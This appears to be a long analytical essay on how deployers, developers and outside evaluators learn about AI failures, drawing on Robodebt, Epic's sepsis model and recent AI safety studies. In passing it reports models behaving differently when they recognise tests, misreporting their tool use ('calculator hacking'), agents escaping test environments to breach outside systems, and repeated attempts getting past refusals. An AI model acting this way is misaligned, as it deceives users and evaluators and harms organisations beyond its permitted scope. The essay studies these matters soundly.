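Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a deployer defending a harmful system. The system was older automation that used fixed rules to compare two sets of records, unlike today's AI models. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and from 2016 the system sent out notices with little human checking.

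Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The system spread that total evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported, they had to explain the difference or face a debt. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the second half. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 she spent on benefits.

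Averaging gave the right answer for people with steady earnings, just as the caesium forecast would have been right on clay soil. But averaging gave the wrong answer for people with irregular work, who were especially likely to have claimed benefits for part of a year.

Ministers and officials defended the scheme when complaints spread at the end of 2016. Recipients published their stories through an online campaign called Not My Debt, and legal aid lawyers took cases to court. In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, that her debt was unlawful. The following May it announced it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

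The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. From March 2017, a member of the welfare tribunal also ruled against averaging. The department did not appeal, which kept those rulings out of public view.

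Some of the deployer's staff had seen the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, warned senior officials in early 2017 that the department was taking money people did not owe. Recipients knew when they had worked and what they had earned. Neither Taylor nor the recipients could stop the scheme, and the government, which could, was counting on the savings.

Recipients had an interest in the outcome too, because some of the debts were real and anyone who owes money has a reason to deny it. Payslips could settle each dispute fortnight by fortnight, but the department left recipients to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

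Neither Robodebt nor Cumbria can show how common such failures are, and some deployers are cautious. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes an AI system that listens to children read and flags those who may have trouble learning. Before a large public school system could use it widely, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see a child's score, ways to avoid stigmatising labels, and formal arrangements for referring flagged children to someone who could help. All three authors work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, so they are probably less critical of such institutions than some outsiders would be. But their example shows that a school can mean well, adopt an accurate system and still lack the staff to act on its results.

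### Developers' interests and outside reviewers

Developers' judgement has similar weaknesses. A developer earns money from releasing models, has a reputation to protect, and may have to rely on the same sort of self-report that misled METR's programmers. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 carried very low risk from automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and METR had earlier found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

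A second view can be useful even when it supports the developer's main conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

METR depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, and Anthropic could remove private information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish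 its broad conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot fully check how it reached those conclusions.

Robodebt is a much worse example of the same dependence. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements but did not call it unlawful. The royal commission later found that officials had acted to mislead the Ombudsman's investigation.

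Adding more observers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a developer, a deployer and a group of affected people each miss 30 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the three together miss 2.7 per cent (0.3³). If all three rely on the same satisfaction scores, they'll tend to miss the same faults, and the figure could stay close to 30 per cent.

The developer and the housing charity might both prefer not to know what happened to low-ranked applicants, so someone whom neither could overrule would have to keep a record of it.

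## Why AI model behaviour is not confined to one place

A record of low-ranked applicants at one housing charity would cover only that charity, while the same model might also be answering patients' questions in one country and writing software in another. A Cumbrian farmer could see much of what mattered on the farm, because the soil, grass and sheep were all there, but a caseworker sees only a tiny part of what a model does. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison between the two cases.

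### A hillside and a model

| Property | A contaminated fell | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One place | Many organisations run copies at once |
| Rate of change | The soil stays the same and the caesium declines over years | The developer often replaces it within months |
| What goes in | One contaminant, radiocaesium | Anything a user types or uploads |
| Route to people | Lamb | Advice, rankings, software and actions on other computers |
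| Misuse | None | Some people try to obtain harmful output |
| Measurement | A radiation monitor and one limit | No agreed unit or instrument |

Change on the fells was slow, which gave people time to learn, but AI users have much less time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI studied four versions of the model behind ChatGPT that the company ran between August 2025 and March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about which tools the model had used. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single version was in use than from one version to the next. OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation.

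A caseworker might learn in October how the model treats very short messages and find in January that it treats them differently. She would still know that frightened people often write short messages. What people know about their clients still applies when the model changes, much as the farmers' knowledge of sheep would have applied to any contaminant in the grass.

Measurement is also harder for AI models. Readings on the fells were rough, but 1,000 Bq/kg meant the same in Wales as in Cumbria. Model safety has no comparable unit, and researchers often have a second model label the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used this method to count how often four models refused harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. A native speaker of each Indian language checked 320 of the labels. Agreement between speaker and model was 0.85 or more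 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu. The labelling model therefore worked less well in Telugu, and it took a Telugu speaker to find out where.

Some people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of AI models, and they can keep trying, whereas nobody was trying to get more caesium out of the peat. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a request a model nearly always refuses can still succeed occasionally. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The failure rate among ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

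A model can also cause harm far from where it is used when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks by operating other software. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that AI agents had left test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations, which had not deployed the agents and in some cases had not noticed the intrusion. People who run a computer system may know it thoroughly but have no experience of the model that breaks into it.

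### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even when the harm stays at the place of use, most sites are too small to see a rare failure. If each use of a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

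(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, regulators expect companies to use the rule when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect.

Suppose a housing charity uses a model 3,000 times and sees no serious failure. It can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of serious failure is below about one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in a million, about 997 out of 1,000 such charities would report that nothing had gone wrong.

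| Number of uses | Highest likely rate if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

Jones and colleagues note that widely used models handle billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand failures for every billion queries. At that rate, the charities would need to pool around 3 million uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

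The rule also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the charity's 3,000 requests were in Polish and none of them went wrong, the charity could rule out only a failure rate above about 5 per cent for Polish speakers. An AI model can therefore have a good overall record while little is known about how often it fails for a minority of applicants.

The calculation also assumes that staff recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when a study reports no harmful events. If caseworkers notice only one failure in ten, the charities need 30 million pooled uses instead of 3 million. Nobody would notice a failure in which a person in danger received a low ranking and never wrote again.

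However, the calculation can understate how useful local observation is, because it assumes that failures are equally likely everywhere. If 1,000 charities each use a system 3,000 times and it fails once in a million uses overall, there will be about three failures in total. If these are spread evenly, each charity has a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing one. But the failure might happen only when people mix two particular languages in a message, and only one charity might serve people who write that way. That charity would then have a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, while the other 999 would never see any.

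A developer that looked only at the total would find three failures in 3 million uses and might dismiss them as chance. Staff at the one charity might see the same failure recur with the same group of people and recognise a pattern. Reports of rare failures are therefore most useful from sites whose users differ most from users elsewhere.

### How developers look for rare failures

Developers can also search for rare failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, put the same query to a model many times to estimate how likely it was to cause a harmful answer. They did this for a small set of queries, then used the highest probabilities to estimate the highest that a much larger set would contain. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is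 a wide margin, but a developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to investigate further. The method also assumes that the test queries are typical of real ones, much as the ministry assumed that clay was typical of the fells.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoided part of that problem by starting from real conversations. They took conversations with an older model, kept everything up to a user's latest message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

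Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools responded, and much less came from a change in what people asked. At the real rate, a charity that used the model 3,000 times would have had about a 65 per cent chance of at least one case, but its staff would probably have seen only an ordinary answer. The developer could detect the behaviour because it could read the model's reasoning and tool use.

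The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from organisations that build the model into their own software. The housing charity would very likely fall into one of these excluded groups. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a million simulated ones.

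### When many copies fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so an input that causes an error in one copy will often cause the same error in others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which concluded that errors become perfectly correlated when institutions use the same model. For chatbots, the correlation can be weaker because their word choice is partly random and each deployer gives them different instructions.

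Shared errors make pooled records less informative than their size suggests. If 1,000 charities all try the same 3,000 practice requests, they have used the model 3 million times but tested it on only 3,000 requests. They learn more about how much its answers vary, but nothing about a request that none of them included. The rule of three would greatly overstate their evidence, because it assumes independent uses.

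Checking one copy of a model against another is not much help either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can cause every agent built on the same model to fail at once, and that their agreement may then be mistaken for reliability. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

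When organisations share a model, they also share its errors, so applying elsewhere may not help someone it has misjudged. An applicant whom one charity's model wrongly ranks low may send a similar form to another charity that uses the same model and get the same result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation separately and still leave society worse off than varied, less consistent judgements would.

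Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and they find the other common objections inconclusive. The effect of a shared model depends on what it replaces. Human caseworkers may have similar prejudices, so even without a shared model, an applicant turned away by one charity would not necessarily get an independent decision from the next.

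Shared weights also make a good local observation about a model more widely useful than a farmer's observation of one fell. A farmer who found heavily contaminated grass there could not tell whether the grass in the next valley was contaminated too. If a charity finds that a model misreads a common phrase, the same fault probably affects every other organisation that uses the model and whose users write that phrase.

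### Models that recognise tests

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 also found that many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined also represented test prompts and real prompts differently internally.

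A model that can recognise a test may not act differently in one. Garg and colleagues tested whether behaviour changes by telling four models that a conversation was a safety test. The models refused harmful requests more often when told this, by 10.6 percentage points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. Without the notice, they refused less often in the Indian languages than in English, but the difference disappeared when they were told. A developer using a recognisable test could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was equally safe in Hindi and English.

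The size of the problem is still uncertain. This experiment does not show how often models would work out for themselves that they were in a test. The four models were also of moderate size, and the researchers report turning off step-by-step reasoning in two of them. Garg and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour.

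If models behave differently in tests, observing them in real use becomes more valuable. A caseworker sees how the model treats a real applicant, which a developer's test may not show. The charity's own trial is less reliable in this respect, because a model might also identify a batch of old cases as a test.

Developers can recover some of this advantage by using real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from standard tests and 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But people where the system is used sometimes know what the person needed or what happened next, which a developer may not be able to tell from reading the conversation.

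### Hazards that no deployer has met

Some dangers cannot be observed in everyday use. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No school or housing charity has experience of this. Anyone seeking such help would try to hide it, and the victims would probably have no connection to the organisation whose system was used.

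Nobody can wait for experience to accumulate here, since even one successful attack could be a catastrophe. Biologists, weapons specialists, developers and governments have to estimate the risk in advance. Collins and Evans's test of relevant experience clearly excludes the caseworkers. The farmers were in a similar position with caesium, but scientists could measure the caesium after it landed, whereas testers of AI models have to judge an attack they hope will never happen.

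Tests of this kind are also easy for a model to recognise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the rest of the scenario was. For the same reason, researchers cannot yet study these risks by observing models in real use.

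Local people can still help improve the safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous microbes may also stop a hospital laboratory from doing its work. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a filter that looks for the term "self-harm" and blocks a public health campaign to prevent it. The campaign's staff can show that the filter causes a problem, but they cannot tell whether the developer could loosen it safely.

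The general public also has a stake in the decision to release such a model, because a biological attack could reach anyone. Wynne's argument about framing applies here, even though the public has no expertise comparable to that of his farmers. People who know nothing about microbes may ask what benefit justifies the risk and who decided that it was acceptable.

### What remains local

Although a model's weights are the same everywhere, people encounter it as part of a system that also includes its users, their language, the working routine and the institution. Schwartz and Waters borrow two terms from the study of disease, calling the randomness in a model's answers the "agent" variable and the variety in how people ask questions and use the answers the "host" variable. They point out that a city planner cannot learn from a clinical trial how a virus will spread through a particular school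 system.

The contributions of the model and the setting can be separated in a simple sum:

harm per use = Σ sᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ

For each type of input i, s is its share of uses at a site, f is how often the model fails on it, and h is the chance that such a failure leads to harm. f depends mainly on the model, while s and h depend on the setting.

Suppose a model wrongly gives a low ranking to 20 per cent of very short requests for housing and 2 per cent of longer ones. At one charity, 5 per cent of requests are short, so the model ranks 2.9 per cent of all requests wrongly. Caseworkers there reread everything with a low ranking and catch half the errors, which leaves about 1.5 per cent. At another charity, 60 per cent of requests are short and nobody has time to reread them, so 12.8 per cent of all requests stay wrongly ranked. The same model harms almost nine times as large a share of applicants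 at the second charity.

The developer could measure both failure rates without visiting either charity, but only if it knew to test short messages separately. It could not learn from the model how many people send short messages or whether anyone rereads the rankings. The calculation for the Cumbrian lambs similarly combined a general rate of loss with a local rate of intake.

A safety question is about the model anywhere if its answer would be the same wherever an identical copy received the same input. It is about the model in a setting if the answer also depends on who sends the input or what happens to the output.

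| Question | What it concerns | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help a novice make a biological weapon? | The model anywhere | Specialist testers and the developer |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | The model anywhere | The developer and outside researchers |
| Could an abuser read the conversation? | The setting | Users and support workers |
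| Do staff have time to check the rankings? | The setting | Caseworkers and managers |
| Can disabled people use answers in the format a public chatbot provides? | The setting | Disabled people who use the service |
| Does the model refuse harmful requests less often in Telugu? | Mostly the model | The developer together with Telugu speakers |
| Does a safety filter block legitimate work? | Both | The affected staff and the developer |
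| Could an agent damage a system outside the organisation? | Both | The developer and the deployer's technical staff |

Language faults are hard to classify because they look local. A model that handles Telugu badly will do so in both Hyderabad and London, so the fault is in the model. But a developer may need a Telugu speaker to recognise it, and the harm depends on how many Telugu speakers use the system and whether they can get help elsewhere.

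Agents are difficult for a different reason. The tendency to go beyond instructions belongs to the model, but what an agent can reach when it does so depends partly on the passwords and permissions the deployer has given it. The developer may test the model thoroughly without knowing that an old account still opens a supplier's database, while the charity's technician may remember the account. Neither could judge the danger alone, and the supplier may not know it exists.

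The Cumbrian hazard wasn't confined to one place either, since the fallout from Chernobyl had crossed several borders. A Cumbrian farmer couldn't say anything useful about the reactor or speak for a farm in Wales, but still knew that fell sheep would lose condition if they were fenced in. The farmers' knowledge was useful within these narrow limits, even though the hazard extended beyond them.

After Chernobyl, nobody could change the caesium that had fallen on other people's land. An AI developer can still change a model for every customer at once if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

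## How a local finding can change a developer's safety model

When a caseworker notices a fault in a model, fixing it may help thousands of organisations that use the same model. But she can't correct the model herself, and the people who can have probably never heard of her charity. Her finding has to pass through six steps and can get lost at any of them.

| Step | What happens at the housing charity | How it can break |
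|---|---|---|
| Notice | A caseworker finds a woman in danger near the bottom of the list | Nobody follows up the people at the bottom |
| Describe | She writes that the model ranks very short messages too low | She blames the wrong cause, or just writes that the rankings are bad |
| Reach the developer | Her manager tells the software supplier, who tells the developer | Someone on the way drops the report or makes it vaguer |
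| Reproduce | The developer tries short and long versions of the same request | The charity can't share private messages, or the model has changed |
| Change | The developer retrains the model or warns its customers | The developer thinks the problem is the charity's to solve |
| Report back | The developer tells the caseworker what it did, and she checks | Nobody replies, and she stops reporting faults |

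Do-Ngoc and Carmel heard about several of these failures in their interviews on systems to combat trafficking. When they asked one investigator whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". The investigator was looking for hidden victims and had not learned on the job to notice the risk of profiling. Another interviewee said that what charities know reaches developers through "a lot of layers in between". A technology developer thought that whoever applies a technology should question the ethics of its use, a belief that gives developers little reason to change anything.

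A useful description also has to name the right cause. Holmes and colleagues warn that evaluators may blame a model for something the workplace caused. If caseworkers are too busy to read past the first twenty names, an urgent request in thirtieth place goes unanswered even when the ranking is reasonable, and a developer who tests the model will find nothing wrong. A description can also mislead when people use the same word differently. LaRosa (2026), in *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence*, discusses an apple-picking robot whose "reliability" may mean measurable performance to engineers, a harvest on time to growers, and safety or surveillance to farmworkers. Engineers who hear that the robot is unreliable could therefore look for the wrong fault.

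Language models make faults harder to reproduce, because the same message can get different answers. If a model goes wrong on a message one time in 20, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95¹⁰). The developer would need 59 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. It can easily run that many, but only if it has the exact message, which the charity may have promised to keep private.

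### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented finding got through most of these steps, although the people who made it were nothing like the Cumbrian farmers. It concerned a statistical model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an American company that sells the record-keeping software used by more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

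Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains how the testing began. The University of Michigan's health system, which had a licence for the model, asked Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher there, to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. Singh became curious about companies that disclosed little about how their tools worked. Epic told customers that the sepsis model was highly accurate, but nobody had independently checked this claim.

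Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on Michigan's own patients and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They took the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and found that sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. They then looked at the model's scores, leaving out any from after a clinician had intervened.

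Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 per cent. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 others who did. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was therefore 33 per cent.

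Epic and Michigan had measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its figures therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but hospitals want warnings about the cases their clinicians haven't recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 adults in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

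Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the gap to what Epic had counted as sepsis. The error was therefore only partly like applying a result from clay to peat. It was also one of framing, in Wynne's sense, because Epic had defined the question before any hospital used the model. Differences between hospitals mattered too. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

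Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before use. The low threshold could explain many of the false alarms but not the poor AUC, which covers every threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, though it implies that Epic's own figures were a poor guide for any hospital that hadn't tuned the model.

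Both sides also relied on the same finding, that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. The Michigan team pointed out that this was only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, while Epic described them as 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, about 38 stays for each of those patients. Whether that is worth doing depends on what other work the nurses would have to leave undone, which the nurses on Michigan's wards were well placed to judge.

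### What Epic changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

These changes closely match the Michigan criticisms, but the study may not have caused them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic said it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study came out. It may have heard similar complaints from customers by then, but the only reason it gave Becker's was a general wish to serve them better. Epic also said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition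 appeared in 2016 and the model in 2018, so Epic still had about two years to test the model against it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. (The 0.63 from 2021 is not directly comparable, because that study defined sepsis differently.)

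| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model had a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

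The new version was better at every site, but about three-quarters or more of its alerts were still false. The thresholds also varied so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, so the study does not show how it performs without local training. It also does not show whether the alerts saved lives.

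The better version spread slowly. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. All four systems in the new study relied on the old version for alerts until they switched, and Michigan's data for the new one begin only in November 2024. Michigan had kept using the old model despite its own researchers' finding, perhaps because it thought a weak alarm was better than none.

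The people who made this correction were certified experts at an organization that used the system. Nurses would have known about the false alarms, but they had no way to notice an alarm that should have sounded and didn't. Someone had to go through thousands of patients' records to count the missed cases. The Epic case is therefore good evidence for testing a system where people use it, but only weak evidence for relying on unwritten local knowledge.

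### How hospitals test such tools now

A hospital can repeat the Michigan test on a smaller scale. It runs the model without showing staff the alerts, compares the scores with patients' outcomes, chooses a threshold and counts how many alerts staff would receive. Wong and colleagues also suggest silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, though this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

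A hospital would need to do this even if the model were equally good everywhere. The share of alerts that are right is

share right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model correctly raises no alert, and p is the share of patients who develop sepsis. At MetroHealth, s was 0.60, c was 0.96 and p was 1.8 per cent, which makes about 22 per cent of alerts right (20 per cent in the table, because c is rounded). If 6.4 per cent of patients developed sepsis, as in Oregon, the same s and c would make 51 per cent right. A developer can estimate s and c from other hospitals, but p has to come from the hospital itself.

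*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from ONC, the US government's health technology office, suggests that hospitals now commonly test their predictive AI. In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals that used it said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79 per cent said they monitored them after introduction. But only about half the hospitals answered the survey, and an evaluation did not have to involve a hospital's own patients. For 2023, Healthcare Dive reports that 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested locally for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do both.

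These hospitals may soon have less to compare their results with. A US rule finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how it performed in outside tests, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). In January 2026 the government proposed dropping this requirement, as part of changes that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes as reducing burden and costs. The Michigan team could show a discrepancy only because Epic had published a figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools, not just the one for sepsis, did worse and varied more in outside studies than in the company's own.

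### Who has to report a fault, and to whom

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* asked where hospitals should report problems with AI. The European Union's AI Act specifies where to report problems with what it calls high-risk systems, such as those that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor these systems and, where relevant, inform the provider, the organisation that put the system on the market. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse evidence of how their systems perform in use, including what deployers send them. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

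Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a system could affect the fundamental rights of the people it acts on before the system is first used. The assessment must cover the likely harms and what the deployer will do if they occur, but the article does not require anyone to consult the affected people. They can complain to an authority under Article 85, but a complaint reaches a developer more slowly than a customer's report.

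Deployers do not have these duties yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but that year it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, a finding might not reach the developer. A firm that builds housing software on another company's model may be the provider, and none of these articles requires it to pass the finding on to that company. If the charity used a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, it could legally become the provider, and its caseworkers would be reporting to their own employer.

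American state laws deal with rarer and larger dangers. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report them within 72 hours. Neither law binds deployers. California must also let the public report critical incidents, but these are events such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A model ranking an applicant too low would not qualify. Outside such laws, Bengio and colleagues note, most management of AI risk is still voluntary.

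*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a channel for reporting more ordinary faults. It is modelled on software security, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them. The paper recommends standard report forms to make flaws easier to reproduce, and disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action. It also recommends a way to send each report to everyone it may concern, because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. This would help a finding reach the developer in a usable form. But the scheme is designed mainly for researchers, and a caseworker may not know which model her software uses. A developer could also accept her report and still decide to change nothing.

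### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. At both companies the evaluators publish their own conclusions, though the company can remove some confidential information.

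People with this access can check steps that outsiders never see, such as whether the developer reproduced a fault and what it did next. But they are independent specialists and don't belong to a community where the model has been deployed. Their equivalent in Cumbria would have been a second laboratory with access to the ministry's files. Such a laboratory could have exposed the error about peat, but someone would still have had to tell its staff that fenced sheep lose weight. These specialists would be more useful to deployers if they also sampled, say, fifty outside complaints and traced what the company had done about each one.

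### What developers can see without asking anyone

A developer might answer that it doesn't need reports, because it already has the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study such conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, groups similar ones and labels the groups, so that staff can look for patterns without reading what any individual wrote. The researchers applied it to a million conversations. It also helped them find conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had wrongly flagged as harmful.

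This route avoids several of the weak steps, since nobody has to write a report or get it past a manager. The developer can also count failures too rare to notice at any one site and find faults that users can't detect, such as the calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues found at OpenAI.

But the developer's records end when the conversation does. They may show that a model ranked a woman's request near the bottom, but not that she lost her home a week later. They also contain nothing from people who never typed anything, such as her children. Developers often exclude business customers' conversations from such studies too, as Williams and colleagues did.

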